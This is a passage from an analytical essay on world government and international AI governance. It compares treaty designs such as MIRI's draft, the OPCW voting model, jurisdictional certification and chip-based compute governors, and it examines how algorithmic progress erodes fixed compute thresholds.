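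The 2024 chapter does not directly address the charge of American dominance, but two of its passages are relevant. One concerns Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a communist state with a huge nuclear arsenal and still made it his goal to eliminate nuclear weapons completely. Deudney sees strong evidence that one-worldist ideas guided Gorbachev's diplomacy with President Reagan and shaped the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War. Soviet physicists had been discussing arms control with Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of international scientific meetings. So an illiberal power will not necessarily refuse mutual restraint. A sceptic could reply that Gorbachev was reforming his country at the time, and that neither side gave up its arsenal.

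The other passage suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could start the union themselves by adopting its teaching and ceremonies, then invite and pressure the nuclear states to join. Such a union would not be an American project, but its founders would have no nuclear weapons to give up. Inoguchi had already complained that *Bounding Power* did not make clear how the world would reach such a government without much violence or a rigid hierarchy. He also pointed out that Deudney had drawn on a Western tradition although similar ideas existed elsewhere.

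### The record since 1945

Craig observes that no powerful supranational body for arms control has emerged since 1945. In his view, fear of retaliation still deters nuclear states, and no institution could stop them from attacking. If weapons that can destroy whole countries push states towards a union, they have done so only weakly for eighty years. But no world state has emerged either, so this record does not support Craig's solution over Deudney's.

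Governments did agree to more modest limits. They restricted nuclear tests and banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica, the seabed and orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that mostly limited missiles and bombers, and around the end of the Cold War they made large cuts. Governments did all this without a world state or the absolute guarantees that Craig thinks rivals require.

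The likely explanation is that each side kept enough weapons to be safe even if the other cheated. Suppose two states have 5,000 warheads each and agree to cut to 2,000. A state that hid 50 extra would gain almost nothing, but if both had agreed to cut to zero, those 50 could decide a war. Craig may therefore be right about the last step to zero and wrong about the cuts before it. Deudney's virtual arsenals are meant to make that last step less dangerous.

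Much of this work has been undone since about 2000. The United States withdrew from several landmark treaties, and its relations with Russia have sunk to their lowest point since the worst days of the Cold War. Deudney blames states for failing to keep up measures that had worked. That may be fair, but members could leave his proposed union too, so it would also last only as long as they wanted it to.

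Wendt offers a reason why states have chosen neither design. Following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, he points out that a nuclear attacker cannot expect to survive the retaliation. Deterrence therefore makes life without a world government tolerable, and states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Creating a common power is also an assurance problem, since no state wants to submit first. Lewis-Jones adds that nuclear states have come to see their arsenals as part of their identity and find the routine of deterrence reassuring. This psychological explanation may well be true of some governments, but it is harder to test, and Wendt's explanation seems sufficient for most of the historical record.

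If deterrence were reliable, neither design would be needed. Deudney thinks the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war, and cites weapons accidents and newer evidence that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought. Eighty years without a nuclear war are consistent with his view. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be about 45 percent, and the chance of a war in the next hundred years would be about 63 percent.

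Nothing since 1945 tests Deudney's fear of a world tyranny, because nobody has built a world state.

### Whether global governance is likely in the long run

Wendt thinks a world state will come whether or not anyone plans it. The driving force in his theory is the desire for recognition, by which he means acceptance by others as someone with rights and standing. People want this as individuals and as members of groups, and will sometimes die for it. He describes five stages, though history may skip some or go backwards for a time:

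1. States recognise no rights in one another. Either the strong conquer the weak or equals wear each other out.
2. States accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, these wars kill more people for less reason.
3. States give up war among themselves, but nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive.
4. States promise to defend one another, but any of them can still withdraw, rearm and decide whom to kill.
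5. A world state takes over that decision and guarantees everyone's standing.

Wendt guesses that a world state will take another 100 to 200 years to form. His most striking evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 today. This decline does not show that the number will fall to one. Decolonisation raised it in the twentieth century. Much of the merging also happened because stronger states conquered weaker ones, and no state can safely conquer a nuclear power.

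In 2015 Wendt also pointed to closer European integration and to great powers asking the United Nations to authorise their wars. He admitted exceptions such as Kosovo and Iraq, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a large, more recent one. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little in human affairs is certain except death. He worries that talk of inevitability distracts from the choices that might make a world state possible.

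*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) argues more broadly that three major schools of international relations theory all contain predictions of eventual global governance. Realists, who stress security and power, can expect it because nuclear weapons make anarchy too dangerous. Liberals, in the sense used in this field, can expect it because trade, international institutions and democracy reinforce one another. Constructivists, who stress ideas and identities, can expect it because of Wendt's argument about recognition.

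These schools are supposed to predict a "world system of governance". Jebari and Adler define this as global institutions that greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes with accepted authority and make cooperation much easier. They expect it to lower the risk of human extinction, partly by ending the rivalry that drives states to develop dangerous weapons and AI without enough care.

The schools agree less than they seem to, because the definition covers three different outcomes. Wendt predicts a world state, Deudney proposes a union without one, and the liberals expect something like a worldwide European Union. So even if the prediction is right, we would not know whether Craig or Deudney is. The realist part of the case also depends heavily on Deudney, who is hardly a typical realist. John Mearsheimer, a much more prominent realist, thinks that institutions mostly serve powerful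 states and that oceans prevent any country from ruling the world. Jebari and Adler reply that modern weapons reach across oceans, but they rely largely on the liberals to answer the objection about institutions.

Their argument shows that lasting global governance is a serious possibility under several views of what motivates states, but not that it will arrive soon. Apart from Wendt, the theorists give no dates, so Jebari and Adler extrapolate from the growth of international institutions and from trade, which rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. They conclude that if global governance comes at all, it will probably take a few centuries. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level in each century, the chance of either within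 200 years, the later end of Wendt's guess, would be about 31 percent.

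## Who makes the rules and who can block them

Limits on AI training go out of date faster than most treaty rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, states would have to halve a compute threshold about every seven and a half months to keep the same models out of reach. A single invention can lower the computation needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

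A treaty that fixed its limits permanently would therefore soon fail, and one that needed every member to ratify every change would not do much better. Most proposals give the power to change the rules to a smaller body. They differ on who should sit on it and how many members should be able to stop a change.

### A council of two

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 creates an Executive Council but no assembly of all the parties. The Council begins with just the United States and China, and both must agree before it sets policy, adopts or funds the budget, or approves inspections of suspected sites.

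The Council also appoints a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The body has seven divisions, whose work ranges from tracking chips to legal compliance. It proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards, and any Council member can veto its decisions. The rules can change in three ways.

| Change | Who makes it | Who can block it | How fast |
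|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a compute threshold, the size of a monitored chip cluster or the limits on research | Director-General | United States or China, by refusing to extend it after 30 days | At once |
| Ordinary change to technical definitions and safeguards | Technical body | United States or China, by veto | No set time |
| Amendment to the treaty's articles | Council, by consensus | United States or China | No set time |

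The other parties do not vote on any of this. The Council has to send them the text of an amendment and explain it. They can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but may reject. Every three years they can also attend a conference to review how the treaty is working.

This makes the arrangement supranational for most of its members and intergovernmental for two of them. If the Council banned a kind of AI research that Brazilian universities do, the ban would bind Brazil. Brazil could complain at the next review conference. It could also withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters.

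The two vetoes even apply to individual projects. A French laboratory would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before carrying out a medium-sized training run.

Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that a treaty adapts more quickly when fewer states have to approve a change. The Council can admit more members, but each would get a veto. If every member had an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a given change, the change would pass 81 percent of the time with two members, 59 percent with five and 21 percent with fifteen. The real figures would differ because governments influence one another, but a much larger council would probably change the treaty more slowly.

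The consensus rule is also supposed to protect the treaty against pressure to relax it, since no government can raise the thresholds alone, but it lets any one government stop the others from lowering them. After two years at the rate above, developers could stay within an unchanged limit and train models that would once have needed nine times as much computation. The draft restricts research on algorithms, which should slow this progress. Even so, a government that wanted more capable AI could get some of it by refusing to lower the thresholds.

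One remedy would be to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless both members agreed to stop. Negotiators would have to predict the rate of progress and might get it wrong, but a state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the other to agree.

### Elected councils and majority votes

The main working alternative is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Article VIII of the convention gives the OPCW a conference of all member states, an elected council and a technical secretariat. The conference oversees the other two, and each of its 193 members has one vote.

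The conference elects 41 states to the council for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Eastern Europe five, and Western Europe and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the countries with the most important chemical industries in their regions, so the states with the most to regulate usually sit on the council.

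On matters of substance, the council needs a two-thirds majority of *all* its members, or 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The conference's rule is a little easier to meet because it counts only members present and voting, though the chair must first delay the vote for 24 hours to seek a consensus.

No member has a veto in either body, but the council has generally worked by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. The Trench, a disarmament website, explains that the negotiators allowed majority votes because they foresaw disagreements that talks would not settle. A state that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise than one that has a veto.

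The OPCW council can stop a surprise inspection only with a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. In MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory by withholding consent.

Another AI proposal stays closer to the chemical weapons model. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with MIRI's treaty but sets up different bodies. Its conference of all parties would elect ten members of a fifteen-member council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, without vetoes. A simple majority would settle most questions.

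The notes to that draft acknowledge that a more central organisation needs more trust, and that governments might suspect its most powerful members of controlling it. A treaty between two states would require each to give up less autonomy, and they could bring in others later. MIRI's draft takes roughly this approach.

### Halving a threshold within a month

Suppose the technical staff discover a training method that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They want to halve the compute threshold within a month, before developers can use the method to build something dangerous.

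Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, without anyone else's approval. Thirty days later, the old threshold returns unless the United States and China have both approved the new one.

The draft leaves unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto over the technical body's decisions during the thirty days. If so, the emergency change might last only a few hours; otherwise, one official could require a great power to obey for a month a limit it had rejected. Negotiators would surely fight over this, because the value of the emergency power depends on it.

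A 41-member council that follows the chemical weapons voting rule could vote on the same decision within a week, because the OPCW rules let the council meet on 72 hours' notice. The change would need 28 votes, so any 14 members could block it by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The United States and China, if both had seats, would need twelve other members to block it with them. The ten Western and five Eastern European members could block it together. The members from Africa, Asia and Latin America would have 26 votes, two short of the number needed to pass it.

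The fifteen-member council in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same thirty-day emergency power, followed by a majority vote of the members present. If all fifteen vote, eight votes are enough. But the council needs ten members to meet, so six states could defeat the new threshold by boycotting the meeting, even if the other nine supported it.

| Body | Votes needed to keep the lower threshold | Smallest group that can block it |
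|---|---|---|
| Two members with vetoes | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Fifteen members, simple majority | 8 if all vote | 6, by staying away |
| Forty-one members, two thirds of all | 28 | 14 |
| Conference of 193, two thirds of those voting | 129 if all vote | 65 if all vote |

A large council is therefore not necessarily slow. The conference could almost meet the deadline too. If a third of the members back a request for a special session, the session must open within 30 days. The 24-hour delay before a vote would then make the decision a day late, but the request could ask for an earlier date.

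The Chemical Weapons Convention's own procedure for technical changes would miss the deadline by a wide margin. The Director-General may take up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the council must then examine it. States first changed the convention's lists of chemicals in November 2019, 22 years after it took effect, according to China Daily. The delay probably came more from a lack of urgency than from the voting rule, since the changes followed recent uses of chemical weapons. Russia proposed one of the two changes, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the other, so rivals can agree on a technical list even without a veto.

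Majority voting has a weakness when the outvoted states are the ones with the AI industry. If 39 members of the large council outvoted the United States and China, the two countries that do most frontier AI development would have to obey a limit they had both rejected, and nobody else could easily make them. Both would foresee this and might never join. The Soviet Union faced the same prospect under the 1946 plan.

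Yet the United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons treaty. One reason may be that losing a vote there does them little harm. The council can ask a violator to correct the violation and can make recommendations, but it takes grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where all three countries have a veto. Another reason may be that they cared less about chemical weapons than they now care about AI. The first reason suggests that great powers would accept majority votes on technical definitions more readily than on punishments. A compute threshold is an awkward case because it is a technical definition that also limits which models a country may build.

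### States without a vote

MIRI's design keeps great powers from being outvoted, but it leaves everyone else out. The result could be strange for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose factories the treaty would need to cover. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan would then follow production rules that China could veto, without having a veto itself.

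Countries could refuse to join, but the draft would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to sign once they understand the danger. They propose persuading the rest with benefits and, where necessary, sanctions.

Drawing on research into how international rules take hold, Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that people who are powerful at home but had no part in negotiating the rules often reject and obstruct them. Rules that strong states force on weak ones tend to be symbolic and short-lived. For example, a government might pass a required AI law but assign only two officials to look for thousands of chips.

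The best evidence on the other side is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined even though it openly favours five nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence. MIRI's draft would also let the Council rewrite the treaty, whereas the five nuclear powers cannot rewrite the Non-Proliferation Treaty on their own. Joining MIRI's treaty would therefore require much more trust than joining the nuclear treaty, whose signatories knew roughly what they had agreed to.

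No single voting rule easily provides speed, great-power consent and a fair voice for everyone else. If each of the two great powers has a veto, decisions are fast only when both agree. A majority vote gives other states real influence, but the great powers can be outvoted. Requiring both a majority and great-power approval would reassure more governments but create more ways to block a change.

The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest using different procedures for different decisions, depending on how important each decision is and how quickly the technology might make it outdated. For example, an official might be able to tighten a threshold for thirty days while an elected council decided whether to keep the change, and the great powers could veto only amendments to the treaty. This seems more promising than using one procedure for every decision. Washington and Beijing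 would still have to accept that they could lose a vote on a threshold, which is a real concession, but a smaller one than giving up control of the whole treaty.

### Beginning with less power

Other proposals put off the argument over vetoes. A *framework convention*, such as the UN climate convention, is a treaty in which states first agree on aims, principles and a way of working, and leave most firm commitments to later agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes one for AI.

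Their convention would begin with only a conference of the parties, so that disputes about other institutions would not delay it. An early protocol on safety could start with a core group of states and later apply to everyone. The protocol would create a council to decide on amendments, enforcement and how much risk states would tolerate. It would also set up a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes.

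The most useful part of this plan is how it divides decisions about thresholds. The council would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the commission would estimate how risky a given kind of AI is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare this with nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. If the council had set a similar figure for AI, and the commission found that models trained with half the permitted computation now exceeded it, the computation limit could fall without another political vote. A state that wanted to stop this would have to dispute the science.

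The science is easy to dispute because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a given AI model will cause a catastrophe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods are at an early stage, and they would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. Governments would then quarrel over what counts as reasonable and who sits on the commission, so some of the politics would shift to those questions. The plan also has no voting rule for the council, which leaves open who could block its decisions. A state could join the convention and take its seat at the conference without ever signing the safety protocol.

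Erdélyi and Goldsmith would start with even less, an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation that begins as an informal forum of governments advised by companies and researchers. At first it would issue only *soft law*, meaning non-binding guidance such as recommendations and standards. It might gain formal powers later if enough states wanted that.

They do not think soft law is ideal for AI, because they expect violations to be hard to detect and states to be tempted to cheat. They think strong oversight will probably be indispensable in the long run. But in 2020 they doubted that governments could agree on what to regulate, or would hand over decisions that affected national security. An informal body could at least get governments talking before they adopted conflicting policies that would be embarrassing to reverse.

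Such a forum could quickly recommend a lower compute threshold, but any state could ignore the recommendation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith themselves say that informal arrangements work best where states gain enough from cooperating that they have little reason to cheat. That may be true in an assurance problem, at least once states trust one another, but in a prisoner's dilemma a recommendation would change very little.

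Erdélyi and Goldsmith's example of a forum that grew stronger is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. States signed it in 1947 and agreed in 1994 to replace its loose arrangements with the World Trade Organization. That precedent is a reason to persist, but 47 years is far too long if superintelligence is only years away. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, has instead stayed informal, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith count it as a success.

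MIRI's team also describes a gradual path, led mainly by the United States and China. In one scenario, the two governments start by declaring that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, test ways to check how chips are being used, and finally agree on binding limits. Other countries can adopt the same reporting methods along the way. This would build trust between the two states that most need it, but the others would again join after the main decisions had been made.

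### Assemblies to write the treaty or advise on it

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that began in December 2024, wants many states to take part from the start. Its coordinator, Guerreschi (2025), argues in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that other countries would refuse strict bans and inspections if China and the United States wrote the treaty alone. He also thinks ordinary treaty talks would fail, as they have on climate change and nuclear weapons.

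He proposes a *constituent assembly*, a meeting to found a new political body. Governments would send delegates to design a global federal organisation for AI within a fixed time. The model is the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, except that China, the United States and other powerful states would get more say than the rest.

How much extra voting weight a country gets makes a great difference. Suppose decisions needed two thirds of a weighted vote. If the United States and China each held 20 percent, neither could block a decision alone, but the two together could. If each held 34 percent, each would have a veto, and the assembly would have much the same problem as MIRI's Council.

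The 1787 precedent is attractive because the American founders got around a rule of unanimity. Amending the existing union's rules required the approval of all thirteen states, but the new constitution took effect among the ratifying states once there were nine of them. Those states, however, already had a common congress and had recently fought a war on the same side. Nine states were also enough to start a working government. A treaty on superintelligence that most of the world ratified without the United States or China would restrain very little frontier AI. The assembly might produce a fairer text, but the two great powers could still block it by staying out.

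A *citizens' assembly* would bypass governments more completely. Its members are ordinary people chosen by lot (sortition) who study a question before making recommendations. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) calls for a Global Citizens AI Assembly that would prescribe solutions and monitor whether states followed the rules. Members would serve for two or three years at most and spend several hours a week in online meetings and consultations.

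Selecting members by lot would give excluded countries a voice they don't have in any council. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. No government would have a veto or choose its country's members, though some governments would put pressure on those members.

Speed might be less of a problem than it seems. Peace Magazine points to Taiwan, which put democratic procedures for governing AI into practice within a few weeks. But Taiwan has a government that can act on its citizens' recommendations, and there is no such government for the whole world. The United States and China seem very unlikely to let an assembly of a hundred people halve a compute threshold. The assembly would have a better chance as an adviser on how much risk people are willing to accept, a question that technical staff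 have no special authority to answer.

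## Turning international rules into limits on companies and chips

A council can lower a compute threshold, but treaties bind states, and companies do most of the training. Proposals differ on how to apply a treaty's limits to companies. In some, each government regulates its own companies and an international body checks the governments. In others, the agreement itself sets how much computing anyone may use, and foreign inspectors or mechanisms built into the chips help enforce that limit.

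### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the approach that relies on governments, which they call *jurisdictional certification*. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards. It would certify a country if the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The standards might require each state to issue three kinds of licence:

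- for any model that takes more than about 10^24 FLOP to train
- for any company that trains models above a set scale
- for any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sell a medical assistant based on it in Japan. It would go through these steps:

1. The company gets a licence from the Canadian regulator by showing that its security is good and that it has followed earlier rules.
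2. Before training, it applies for a licence for the model and describes the data, the training method and the hardware. The company or an outside evaluator assesses how dangerous the model could be.
3. It rents chips from a licensed data centre, which may not serve unlicensed companies or projects and must report large training runs.
4. The regulator checks that the company ran the project it described on the hardware it named. It then sets conditions for releasing the model and protecting the weights.
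5. The company exports the assistant. Japan lets it in because Canada has a certificate, as does every other country whose AI went into the product.

The international organisation audits Canada and never inspects the company itself. If Canada fails the audit, Japan and the other members stop importing Canadian AI products, and they may also stop selling chips to Canada. The company would lose its Japanese customers even if it had obeyed every rule, so it would have a strong reason to press its government to fix the problem. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to punish any violations itself.

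Trager and colleagues leave inspection to national regulators mainly to protect secrets. An inspector who understood a training method well enough to judge its safety might also be able to copy it. But the organisation would still need some of this knowledge to set its thresholds. If an American laboratory found a method ten times as efficient, the threshold should fall tenfold, and explaining why could reveal the method. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, much as intelligence services share findings but not sources with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Rivals might then suspect that the standard was really meant to hold them back.

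### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The model comes from industries where countries already check one another's regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground planes. The American aviation regulator runs its own assessments against the agency's standards, and if a country fails, it can keep all of that country's airlines out of the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

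Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "black" or "grey" list.

These bodies also help countries improve. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, the aviation agency brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there.

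Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The accident figures are weak evidence that audits work, since aircraft also became much better. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure too. The precedents do support the claim that governments will change their laws to keep access to markets.

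AI would be harder to control at the border than ships or planes. A port official can see where a ship is registered, but a Japanese hospital could use an uncertified model over the internet without anything passing through customs. Great powers also have more reason to disagree about AI, because each might want its own companies to get ahead, whereas they all want planes to land safely.

Punishing a violator usually hurts the punisher too, so each government prefers to leave it to the others. To counter this, Trager and colleagues propose certifying a state only if its own law already restricts trade with uncertified countries. A government that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its own certificate.

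This would put great pressure on a small country but much less on a large one. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to choose between American AI and their own certificates. Each member that chose American AI would shrink the market the rest could offer. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a key market could set off such a cascade.

A more basic limitation is that the scheme covers only civilian AI. A government could regulate its companies perfectly and still build a superintelligence in a military laboratory. Certification could keep countries from using lax rules to compete for business, but it would not stop an arms race between governments.

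### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adds a reward for joining. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise get little, and keep dangerous AI away from non-members. As in certification, an international body would agree on standards and governments would apply them. A state that broke the rules could be expelled, losing access to frontier chips and models.

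The United States and its allies could make this offer because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. The benefits might be cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to lead in deciding what they need.

He also warns that a country could collect the benefits and then leave. If Kenya received 5,000 chips, for example, it could keep them after being expelled. If it instead received time on 5,000 chips in another member's data centre, the members could end its access the same day, but Kenya would have to worry that they might do so over an unrelated dispute. Remote access therefore protects the members that provide the chips, but its risk to recipients gives them less reason to join.

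O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. This question matters a great deal for China, which is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States or its allies. The more it succeeds, the less it would lose by staying out. O'Keefe also thinks the plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be lenient with projects that serve their own security. Like certification, the plan would therefore do more to restrain companies than rival states.

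### The MIRI limits on training and chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty leaves much less to national regulators. It sets these limits directly:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved techniques only |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
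| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only at monitored sites |

Trager and colleagues also use 10^24 FLOP, but as the threshold for licensing. The Canadian company could get a licence for its model under their scheme, but the MIRI treaty would require Canada to stop it.

The ban would be drastic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By their count, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. The treaty's technical body could let projects such as self-driving cars and medical AI exceed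 the limit under supervision.

A company that wanted to train in the monitored range would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. Inspectors would check that the company used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

The chip limit is meant to make secret training slow. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and real training might use half of that capacity. Sixteen chips would then perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed they would need:

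- about two weeks for 10^22 FLOP
- almost five months for 10^23 FLOP
- about four years for 10^24 FLOP
- about 400 years for 10^26 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and one of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. They assume the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles an H100's speed. Two years is a long time to hide a project that would produce a model well below the frontier.

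A cheat could save time by using several sites. Ten sites with 16 chips each could do the four-year job in about five months if the connections between them caused no delay. This would be illegal, because the treaty would count linked sites as one cluster, but no single site would be large enough to attract attention. Training a large model across ordinary internet connections is now difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. To keep it difficult, the treaty would also restrict research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

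### Chips that report to an international office

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher limit, 10^27 FLOP, and relies more on the hardware to enforce it. The scheme would start in the United States. Companies would register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers would build controls into their products. A cluster with the power of about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The company in charge of the chips, which Aguirre calls the custodian, would report how much computation they did to a national agency.

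The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency. Custodians would send their figures to an office in that agency as well as to the national agency. Later, the chips would also send reports directly to the international office.

Suppose a custodian reported 4 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run, but its chips recorded 1.2 × 10^27. The international office would see the difference without entering the building or looking at the model. A government could not hide the run by altering its national records. This works only if a determined state can't tamper with the chips. Scher and colleagues think good tamper-resistant chips may be two to five years away, so they would rely on inspectors at first.

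The governor would also be very powerful, because it could stop a model by withholding permission. Aguirre mentions that chips could require signatures from several governors. If the chips needed signatures from any two of Washington, Beijing and the international agency, no single office could shut them down or keep them running.

Below the limit, Aguirre would use national licences and lawsuits. The developer of a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers could avoid this rule by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. Legislators could introduce the liability rule before regulators had written detailed standards. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe may be of little use, and Aguirre agrees that regulation ultimately has to prevent the largest dangers.

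The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 10^26 FLOP to Aguirre's limit in about 17 months. His plan would therefore stop the growth soon, while MIRI's would reverse almost three years of it.

### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Both limits would loosen as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it would be 81 times higher after four years. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began, which is close to the largest runs of early 2026.

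The chip limit would weaken too. A model that initially took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP four years later, so sixteen H100s could train it in 18 days instead of four years.

The threefold figure is itself uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then modelled ability as

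C = k ln F + b

where C is ability, F is training computation, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

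Their full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. It is this wide partly because k was much lower for one of the three families than for the others. Six is a reasonable central estimate, but it would be unwise to base a treaty on it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a lower figure by testing individual inventions. They trained small models with and without various improvements and estimated how the benefits would grow with scale. Their total for 2012 to 2023 works out at about 2.1-fold a year. The difference matters a great deal after four years:

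| Yearly gain | Work done by the same computation after four years | Time for 16 H100s to train a model that first took 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 19 times as much | 74 days |
| Threefold | 81 times as much | 18 days |
| Sixfold | 1,296 times as much | 27 hours |

Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain to two changes. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers trained the models to a higher standard.

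This suggests that a limit on computation might slow the technical progress that would weaken it. Companies could not get the gains that appear only at larger scales, and would find it harder to discover which new ideas produce them. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about regulation.

It would be a mistake to rely too much on this estimate. It covers gains at a 2023 level of computation, and the MIRI limit is about 77 times that level, so companies would keep all the gains it includes. The experiments behind it also used tiny models and left out inventions since 2023. Even at the slower rate it gives, a fixed limit would become 19 times as generous within four years.

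Aguirre also expects that as chips get faster, a rule for clusters of a given power will cover smaller and smaller groups of machines, and it might eventually cover single chips. His agency could lower the training limit to make up for better algorithms, but he thinks such limits mainly gain time.

### Computation after the initial training

A threshold can also miss computation that developers use later. They use some for *post-training*, which means training an existing model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. They use more for *inference*, which means running the finished model. Reasoning models use a lot of inference because they work through a problem at length before answering.

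In Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation would have, though the models cost much more to run. If that is right, a reasoning model at the MIRI limit would perform like an older kind of model trained with 10^25 FLOP. That one change would equal about two years of progress at a threefold gain per year.

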